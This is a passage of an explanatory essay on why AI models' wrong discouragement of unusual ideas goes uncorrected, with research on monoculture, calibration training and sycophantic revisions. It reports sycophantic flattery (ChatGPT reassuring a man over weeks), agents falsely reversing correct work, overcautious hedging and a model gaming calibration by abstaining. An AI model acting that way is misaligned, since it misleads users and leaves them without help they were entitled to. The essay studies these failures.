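*Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004) tested the argument with a computer game in which players decide whether to eat beans of different shapes and markings. Some kinds add energy and others drain it, but players see a bean's effect only if they eat it. In the first experiment, 88 students later identified 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones. In another version, players also saw what a rejected bean would have done, and the difference disappeared. This is strong evidence that the difference came from the missing feedback and not from a tendency to pay more attention to bad outcomes.

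The last experiment added advice from two supposed earlier players. Before playing, 75 students read notes that either recommended round beans with few speckles or warned against them, and either kind of note could be false. Students who read a false recommendation ate the bad beans at first, but by the fourth encounter they avoided them as often as students who read a correct warning. Students who read a false warning ate fewer of the good beans from the start, and this changed little over 15 encounters. By the end, they were much worse than the other groups at judging those beans. Among students for whom the beans were good, those who ate more of them tended to judge more accurately later (correlation 0.89).

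Weaker advice has less effect. In Eiser, Shook and Fazio (2007), *Attitude learning through exploration*, 90 students received a note from only one earlier player, advising them in general terms either to eat or to avoid beans when in doubt. The advice had no reliable effect overall, but among students who followed it closely, those told to avoid beans were worse at recognising good ones than those told to eat them.

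The cautious students were also pleased with how they had played. Those who had followed the advice more closely rated their own strategy higher (a correlation of 0.54), but there was no such link among students told to eat more. Across both groups, students who ate a larger share of the bad beans rated their strategy lower, while the share of good beans they ate was unrelated to their ratings. A developer who follows wrong advice not to do something may likewise feel the decision went well, because nothing visibly went wrong.

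The same pattern appears in judgements of other people. In Fetchenhauer and Dunning's *Why So Cynical?* (2010), people watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in a game played for money. They greatly underestimated how many were trustworthy. Paying them for accuracy didn't reduce the error, but feedback about the strangers they had not trusted did.

### What each mistake costs

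An error that is hard to correct may still be cheap. By the earlier rule for when an idea is worth trying, its chance of working has to exceed a threshold:

$$p > \frac{\text{cost}}{\text{benefit}}$$

Suppose a test takes one day and a success would save 20. The test is then worth running if the idea has more than a 5% chance of working. With a 15% chance, testing it saves 0.15 × 20 − 1 = 2 days on average. If the model's answer makes the developer think the chance is 2%, the expected saving looks like 0.4 days, which is less than the day the test takes, so the developer drops the idea and loses an expected 2 days. If the test takes ten days, the chance would have to be above 50%, and dropping the same idea is the right decision.

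The table compares errors in each direction, assuming that the developer believes the advice.

| Cost of trying | True chance | Chance implied by the advice | Developer's decision | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 15% | 2% | Drops a good bet | 2 days |
| 1 day | 2% | 15% | Tries a bad bet | 0.6 days |
| 10 days | 60% | 15% | Drops a good bet | 2 days |
| 10 days | 15% | 60% | Tries a bad bet | 7 days |

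With a one-day trial, wrong encouragement wastes at most one day, while wrong discouragement can lose up to 19 days. With a ten-day trial, either error can lose up to ten days. But few unusual ideas have a 60% chance of working, so wrong encouragement will usually be the more common mistake and waste more time.

A short test can change whether an idea is worth trying. Suppose the developer can use one of the ten days to build a prototype that shows whether the idea works, and spends the other nine only if it does. Trying is then worthwhile when *p* × (20 − 9) > 1, or when *p* is above about 9%. The idea with a 15% chance is now worth pursuing, so suggesting a one-day prototype is better advice than either "yes" or "no".

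Reuse also lowers the threshold. If a success would save 20 days in each of five projects, the total benefit is 100 days, so a one-day test is worth running at any chance of success above 1%. Even the pessimistic estimate of 2% would then justify it. A developer who is told only "don't" has no estimate to compare with the threshold, and so can't tell that the test is worth running.

### When everyone asks the same model

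Other people's attempts can supply the missing feedback. *Hot Stove Effect*, Denrell's summary of the research, notes that friends and bosses expose people to things they would otherwise have avoided. A developer who gave up on the single-point update might later read about someone who made it work. But if the same model has discouraged everyone, there may be no success to read about.

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same model. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can leave society worse off than independent, noisier judgements would, even when it looks like the best choice to each user.

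Suppose 20 developers have the same good idea, and each asks an adviser that wrongly rejects good ideas 25% of the time. On average, five of them will get a wrong "no". If the advisers' errors are independent, the chance that all 20 get one is 0.25<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a trillion. If they all ask one model that always gives the same verdict, the average is still five, but the chance that all 20 get a wrong "no" is 25%, so there is a real chance that nobody tries the idea.

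Repeated questions to one model are not perfectly correlated, as the two agents with opposite verdicts on the HAWK attack showed, but they can come close. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the correlation *ρ* between errors in separate runs of the same model. Across four model families, it was 0.68 on average, where 1 means that the runs always fail on the same questions. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

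$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.68} \approx 1.4$$

Ten agents running on one model were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%.

Using different models helps less than one might hope, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that the problem could grow as models improve. This is consistent with the earlier finding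 that coding models agreed on forecasts that were mostly wrong.

The researchers also simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview at any firm, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% isn't the share who were wrongly rejected.

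Correlation has advantages too. In a version of the simulation where each firm could hire only one person, firms did best with the latest models, which were more alike than a random selection but more accurate. By analogy, 20 developers might do better with one excellent adviser than with 20 poor ones, even though its rare mistakes would affect all of them.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure monoculture. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that estimates of it can almost disappear depending on what the analyst counts as independent behaviour and which models and questions the comparison includes. The 33% baseline, for example, assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen. If one of them is a common misconception, unrelated models could choose it without sharing a flaw. The cause of a shared mistake matters for explaining why models agree, but whatever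 the cause, a developer who asks two models for a second opinion won't discover a mistake they both make.

None of these studies measured whether models reject the same unusual designs. They make it plausible that different models would wrongly reject the same design, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Most unusual ideas fail

A good adviser often has to discourage people. Suppose a developer has 100 unusual ideas, each of which takes a day to test and would save 20 days if it worked. If only two work, testing them all takes 100 days and saves 40. A model that rejected every idea would be right 98 times and leave the developer 60 days better off than testing them all.

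Attempts to protect good ideas also have drawbacks. Denrell and March find that slower or less precise learning makes people more willing to try new things, but also more likely to persist with options that are poor in the long run. Similarly, someone who tastes apples that look rotten will find that most of them are rotten.

A wrong "no" does less harm when the developer has time for only one idea, because the day goes to another idea instead. If the developer drops an idea with a 15% chance and spends the day on one with a 12% chance, the second idea is worth 0.12 × 20 − 1 = 1.4 days on average, so the bad advice loses 0.6 days instead of 2. The loss matters little to someone with a long list of promising ideas, but much more to someone with only one, or when the lost idea was far better than the rest.

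Some trials are also dangerous or irreversible, so people learn from a failure only after the harm is done. Raman and colleagues' other example of one-sided feedback is a prisoner who stays in custody because of a prediction of further crime. Nobody finds out whether the prediction was right, but finding out would mean releasing the prisoner and risking a new victim. In software, an experiment on a live database might destroy records that would take 500 days to rebuild. A 1% chance of that adds five days to the expected time for a one-day test and raises the threshold for running it from 5% to 30%. Testing on a copy of the database removes most of that risk, which is another reason to look for a safer trial before dropping the idea.

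### Encouragement that nobody tests

Models can also be sycophantic, flattering users or agreeing with them even when the users are wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that it described as overly flattering or agreeable. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In the paper's experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies as better and trusted it more, so their reactions would not have warned the model's developer of a problem.

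The New York Times described a more serious case in August 2025. Over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, ChatGPT convinced a man near Toronto that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. He asked more than 50 times whether it was real, and the chatbot kept reassuring him. He stopped believing in it after another model, Google's Gemini, discouraged him by telling him that the discovery was almost certainly not real.

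Wrong encouragement is corrected only if the person tests the idea in a way that doesn't depend on the model. The man in Toronto kept asking ChatGPT instead, so each new answer repeated the error. Training models to discourage people less could make such cases more common unless the models also became better at telling good ideas from bad ones.

### When the asymmetry holds

Wrong discouragement is harder to correct when only those who try an idea can see the result, and when that result is quick and clear. The second condition often fails in programming. Suppose an idea has a 15% chance of being sound, and a sound idea would work at the first attempt 70% of the time. After one failed attempt, the chance that it is sound is:

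$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.3}{0.15 \times 0.3 + 0.85} \approx 5\%$$

The developer now has a good reason to stop, but about one time in 20 the abandoned idea will be sound. So trying an idea, like getting bad advice, can lead someone to reject it wrongly and never find out. An enthusiast can make the opposite mistake and blame every failure on the code rather than the idea, and then wrong encouragement goes uncorrected too.

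Wrong discouragement is also the more harmful error when a trial takes little time and effort compared with the benefit, can't do lasting damage and doesn't displace something better. The charting script meets these conditions because it takes minutes, changes nothing permanent and has a clear result. If the developer instead wants to rebuild the whole program on an untested framework, the work could take months and its failure might be hard to interpret. A false "yes" could then easily do more harm than a false "no", unless a small prototype can settle the main doubt first.

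## What makes models state uncertainty more accurately?

Training that scores a model's stated confidence against outcomes can make that confidence more accurate, but the improvement doesn't always extend to unfamiliar questions. Coding agents also judge complaints about their work better if they write down their evidence and confidence before reading the complaints. Nobody seems to have tested either method on untried designs, so the advice for developers below is partly inference.

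### What developers ask for

Anthropic trains Claude partly on a constitution, a description of the values and behaviour the company wants from the model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) lists calibration as one part of honesty. Claude should avoid conveying beliefs with "more or less confidence than it actually has". Its confidence should follow the evidence, even when that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies.

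A library's manual is also an official source, though a lesser one. Under the same principle, if the source code shows that the charting library can update a single point, Claude should tell the developer, even if that contradicts the manual. If the manual doesn't cover the subject, there is no official position to defer to.

Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to "engage critically with speculative ideas rather than giving empty validation", and they call deliberately vague answers "epistemic cowardice". A developer with an unusual design should therefore get real criticism. The first quotation is only about flattery, but the rule on calibration covers groundless discouragement too.

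OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec, which it revised in August and October 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August version clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty in the October version includes the model being truthful about what it is unsure of.

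Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reads the spec as telling the model to warn people who are making a mistake but leave the decision to them. On that reading, a model asked to help with an unusual design would state its doubts and then help build it. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases.

Both companies present these documents as aims. Askell and Carlsmith admit that Claude may fall short of the constitution, and OpenAI calls its Spec partly "a target for where we want model behavior to go".

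### Rewarding honest probabilities

In ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, a model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so the training doesn't encourage it to state low confidence in a weak guess. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, cites evidence that this kind of reinforcement learning can make calibration worse.

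Damani and colleagues changed the reward in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). As *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* describes it, the reward combines correctness with a Brier term for the stated confidence. With *y* for the outcome and *c* for the confidence, that gives:

$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

Suppose the model's answer has a 20% chance of being right.

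| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.45 |

The honest number earns the most, and a little algebra shows that it always does. If *p* is the true chance of being right, the average reward is:

$$p\left[1-(1-c)^2\right] - (1-p)c^2 = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

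The last term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true chance. The *p*² term grows with the chance of being right, so the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The reward needs both parts because, with the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a nonsense answer and stating 0% confidence.

*CalibraRL* (2026) adapts the idea to answers drawn from retrieved documents, which is closer to the developer's situation. The model scores 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, minus a penalty similar in form to the Brier score in either case. It can also earn a separate, adaptive reward for abstaining. Removing either the penalty or the abstention reward made the results worse overall. With both, the models' confidence was better calibrated on the questions they answered. This is a weaker result than better calibration on all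 questions, because a model can improve its calibration on the questions it answers by declining the hard ones.

### Why a correct incentive can fail

Rewarding a model for stating its confidence honestly doesn't guarantee that it will learn to do so. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* describes several attempts to train Qwen3-14B with an RLCR-style reward on trivia questions. In the longest run, which lasted 437 steps, average confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while accuracy moved between 69% and 81%. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.12 to 0.22 only because accuracy changed. The researchers tuned these runs only lightly, so more careful tuning might have worked.

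One possible reason for the failure is that the reward for correcting overconfidence is small. At 92% average confidence and 75% accuracy, lowering average confidence to 75% would increase the model's reward by (0.92 − 0.75)², or about 0.03 per answer. Raising accuracy by less than two percentage points, with confidence unchanged, would increase it by the same amount.

Training also can't reward lower confidence unless the model sometimes states it. In this kind of training, the model answers each question several times, and the better-scoring attempts become more likely. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that under RLCR, confidence stayed bunched at a few high values. Wrong answers rarely came with low confidence, so the reward had few such attempts to reinforce. First teaching the model with worked examples, to widen the range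 of numbers it used, lowered Brier scores and raised AUROC during the later training without reducing accuracy.

*CALIBER* (2026) encountered a similar problem when it trained models to state their confidence before and after reasoning. The estimates made before reasoning collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. *CALIBER* fixed this by first training only those estimates, until they were varied enough for the remaining rewards to work.

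Models can also become better calibrated without reinforcement learning. Ordinary training on examples of better-calibrated confidence lowered the ECE of the same starting version of Qwen3-14B to 0.031 on questions like those in training.

### What the training teaches

Researchers train models to state their uncertainty on trivia and mathematics problems, which rarely resemble a developer's question about an obscure library. The training should carry over to such questions if the model has learned to recognise when its evidence is weak, but not if it has only learned which kinds of trivia it tends to get wrong.

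*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) compared ways of training a model's confidence, one of which used labels marking answers right or wrong. That method lost its advantage over the others when the model was trained on general trivia and then answered biomedical questions. The labels had evidently taught the model something about trivia that didn't hold for medicine. The result doesn't show that the model's confidence became useless on biomedical questions.

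*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a separate "companion" to judge it, using answers the model produced at many stages of its training. A companion trained on mathematics stayed well calibrated on factual questions, where its lead over RLCR-type methods was larger than on mathematics. It could also judge models trained in other ways, though less well when their internal states differed a lot from those it was trained on. A plausible explanation for this transfer is that answers from the model's weaker stages expose the companion to more kinds of mistakes.

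A model can also be well calibrated on average when its confidence doesn't reflect the quality of its reasoning. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Calibration training lowered their ECE, but their confidence became no better at reflecting flaws in their reasoning or at distinguishing sound reasoning from unsound. SuffiCE addresses a similar weakness by training models to adjust their confidence when the evidence changes.

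All of these methods require data on which answers were right. *Position* points out that a model can't supply this information itself, so calibration depends on an outside source of truth. A list of answers is enough for trivia, but checking discouraging verdicts requires someone to try the rejected ideas. A company could pay for a few thousand short experiments and train a model on the results, much as researchers have trained a small model to pick the better of two research ideas. That would teach the model about short experiments, but the trivia results are a reason to doubt that it would learn much about designs that take months.

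### Reading novelty from internal states

Models tend to give research ideas middling novelty scores, and Schopf and colleagues tried to correct this without retraining the model. Their method, Think-Probe-Respond, has three steps:

1. The model reasons about an idea using written descriptions of the five novelty levels, with no numbers attached.
2. At the end of the reasoning, a probe reads the model's internal state and picks a level.
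3. The program inserts the description of that level into the model's text, and the model writes a justification for it.

On nine open models, the method scored on average 22% higher than the best alternative on macro-F1. For each of the five levels, this measure combines the share of ideas at that level that the judge finds with how often the judge is right when it picks that level. It then averages the five results equally. The open models scored between 20 and 25 out of 100, while leading closed models that simply gave a score got 15 to 17.

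The probe averages about 22, a small improvement over chance. Someone who guessed at random, picking each level as often as the human reviewers did, would score about 20. A judge that never uses the top and bottom levels scores zero on both, so spreading guesses across all the levels raises the score by itself.

It is also unclear how much the reasoning contributes. Probes of the model's internal state averaged about 20 at the first token of the reasoning, 19 halfway through and 22 at the end. Schopf and colleagues appear to have chosen the end after comparing these points on the test ideas, which would inflate the result. They conclude that a model's assessment of an idea's novelty forms during reasoning, but such small differences are weak evidence for that.

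Users of closed models can't apply the method. It also measures only novelty, but a developer mostly wants to know whether the chart will update.

### Recording a bet before the argument

An agent may give in when a user objects to its work, even if the work was correct. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, calls this a false reversal if it breaks something that worked. When a user complained without giving details, ordinary agents lowered their confidence by the same amount whether or not their work was correct, even though such a complaint is hardly evidence of anything.

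Bui's remedy comes from a book on decision-making by Annie Duke, who recommends that before you learn the outcome, you write down what you believe, why, and how sure you are. Before reading the user's reply, the agent privately lists its main claims, with the evidence for each and a confidence between 0 and 1. It also notes which claims it hasn't checked. Its next step depends on its confidence and on how specific the user's complaint is.

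| Confidence in the claim | Vague complaint | Specific complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Keep the work and ask which case failed | Check the reported fault, and revise only if it is real |
| Below 50% | Ask a question before editing | Fix that part and leave the rest alone |

Bui tested the method on five of Google's Gemini models. The table shows the rate of false reversals for three of them, without and with the list.

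| Task | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing code patches (SWE-Together) | 28% → 0% | 13% → 0% | 9% → 0% |
| Open-ended questions (SycEval) | 17% → 8% | 13% → 6% | 9% → 4% |
| Professional reports | 93% → 7% | 27% → 0% | 0% → 7% |

The test on reports was small. Its percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so Argon's increase probably comes from a single report. The results for patches and the comparison of timing are more convincing. Most of the benefit disappeared when the agent wrote the same list after reading the complaint.

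Simply telling an agent to be more stubborn also reduced false reversals, but only because it rejected valid corrections too. Bui therefore scores both errors together:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{(1 - \text{false reversal rate}) + \text{successful correction rate}}{2}$$

An agent that ignores every complaint has no false reversals and no successful corrections, so it scores 0.5, the same as one that gives in every time.

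In another version, which needs no user, the agent drafts its answer, lists the claims that must be true for the draft to be right, and checks the weakest one before submitting. This improved accuracy and confidence estimates for all five models. Bug-finding prompts for patch reviewers work similarly.

The experiments all began with work the agent had already done. Questioning a "no" is different, because the verdict itself may be wrong. Suppose an agent has recorded 90% confidence that the charting library can't update one point. If the developer replies "Are you sure?", the agent should stand by its verdict under the rule. If the developer replies that the data sits in an ordinary array, the agent should check. The most useful part of the list here is its evidence column, because an entry such as "the tutorial doesn't mention it; not checked" shows the developer how little evidence supports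 the 90%.

### Four questions to ask about a "no"

A developer can't retrain the model, but can ask it four things: which source supports its "no", whether that source is complete, how likely the idea is to work, and what the easiest way to test it would be. No study has tested the four together. The table shows the nearest evidence for each.

| Question | Nearest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
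| Which source supports the "no"? | Links to sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones | Tested on quiz questions |
| Is the source complete for this question? | Structured prompts changed small models' error rates in CROWN-QA, but the models still misjudged sources whose coverage was only implied | Tested, though not on software manuals |
| What is the probability that it works? | GPT-5's stated numbers were fairly informative on factual questions, and Claude Sonnet 4's were not | Tested on answers, not on ideas |
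| What is the cheapest test? | None | Inference |

For the charting library, the model might reply that it relied on the tutorial, which covers only common tasks, that there is a 60% chance the library can do the task, and that a ten-line script would test this. Unlike a flat "no", this reply gives the user a reason to run the script. An estimate of 3% based on the full reference would usually be a reason to try something else.

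Developers should check for themselves whether the page is complete. Looking at its title often takes less time than another round of questions. They can also put the answer in the prompt, for example by writing that the attached file is a tutorial and omits most options.

The probability is only useful if it refers to something that can be checked. "Will version 5 redraw one point in under ten milliseconds?" is a better question than "Will this work?", which leaves room for the kind of disagreement Silva had with his models over which baseline to beat. Bui's results on timing suggest asking for the probability before showing any hope or annoyance, though nobody has tested this with discouraging verdicts.

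The test a model proposes should take as little work as possible and be able to change the decision. A model that proposes rebuilding the whole program has described the project instead of a test. Asking what result would change the model's recommendation may produce a smaller test.

Over time, a developer can also measure how often a model is wrong when it says no to an idea, by trying a random sample of the ideas it rejected. If the model was right about all 20 ideas in a sample, its true error rate is probably below 14%. That estimate is too rough to compare two models, but it is enough to detect a model that is wrong a third of the time. The check only makes sense for ideas that are quick and safe to try.

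### What more caution costs

Making a model hedge everything is an easy way to reduce its overconfidence. Askell and Carlsmith reject this "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" approach and warn against treating an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce unnecessary caveats, dead ends and "overly declarative phrasing". These aims are compatible if the model drops caveats from answers it has good reason to trust and avoids flat statements in the rest. If it can't tell which answers are reliable, removing caveats will make some wrong answers sound more certain.

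Bui found that having an agent write a full list of claims at every turn used more tokens and could commit it too early to an unfinished draft. In long coding sessions, the agent therefore wrote the list only when its overall confidence was below 90%. This also led it to fix more real bugs than an ordinary agent. But an overconfident agent would skip the list in some of the cases where it was most needed.

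A new prompt may also make a model more willing to approve ideas without making it better at telling which ones will work, so it wrongly rejects fewer ideas but wrongly approves more. Suppose again that 40 of 200 unusual ideas would work, and that a model wrongly rejects 10 of those and wrongly approves 20 of the rest. A more encouraging prompt might cut the wrongful rejections to 4 and raise the wrongful approvals to 60. Someone who tried every approved idea would then run 46 more tests and find 6 more successes. If each success saves 20 days and each test takes one day, the change gains 120 − 46 = 74 days. If each test takes ten days, it loses 340 days.
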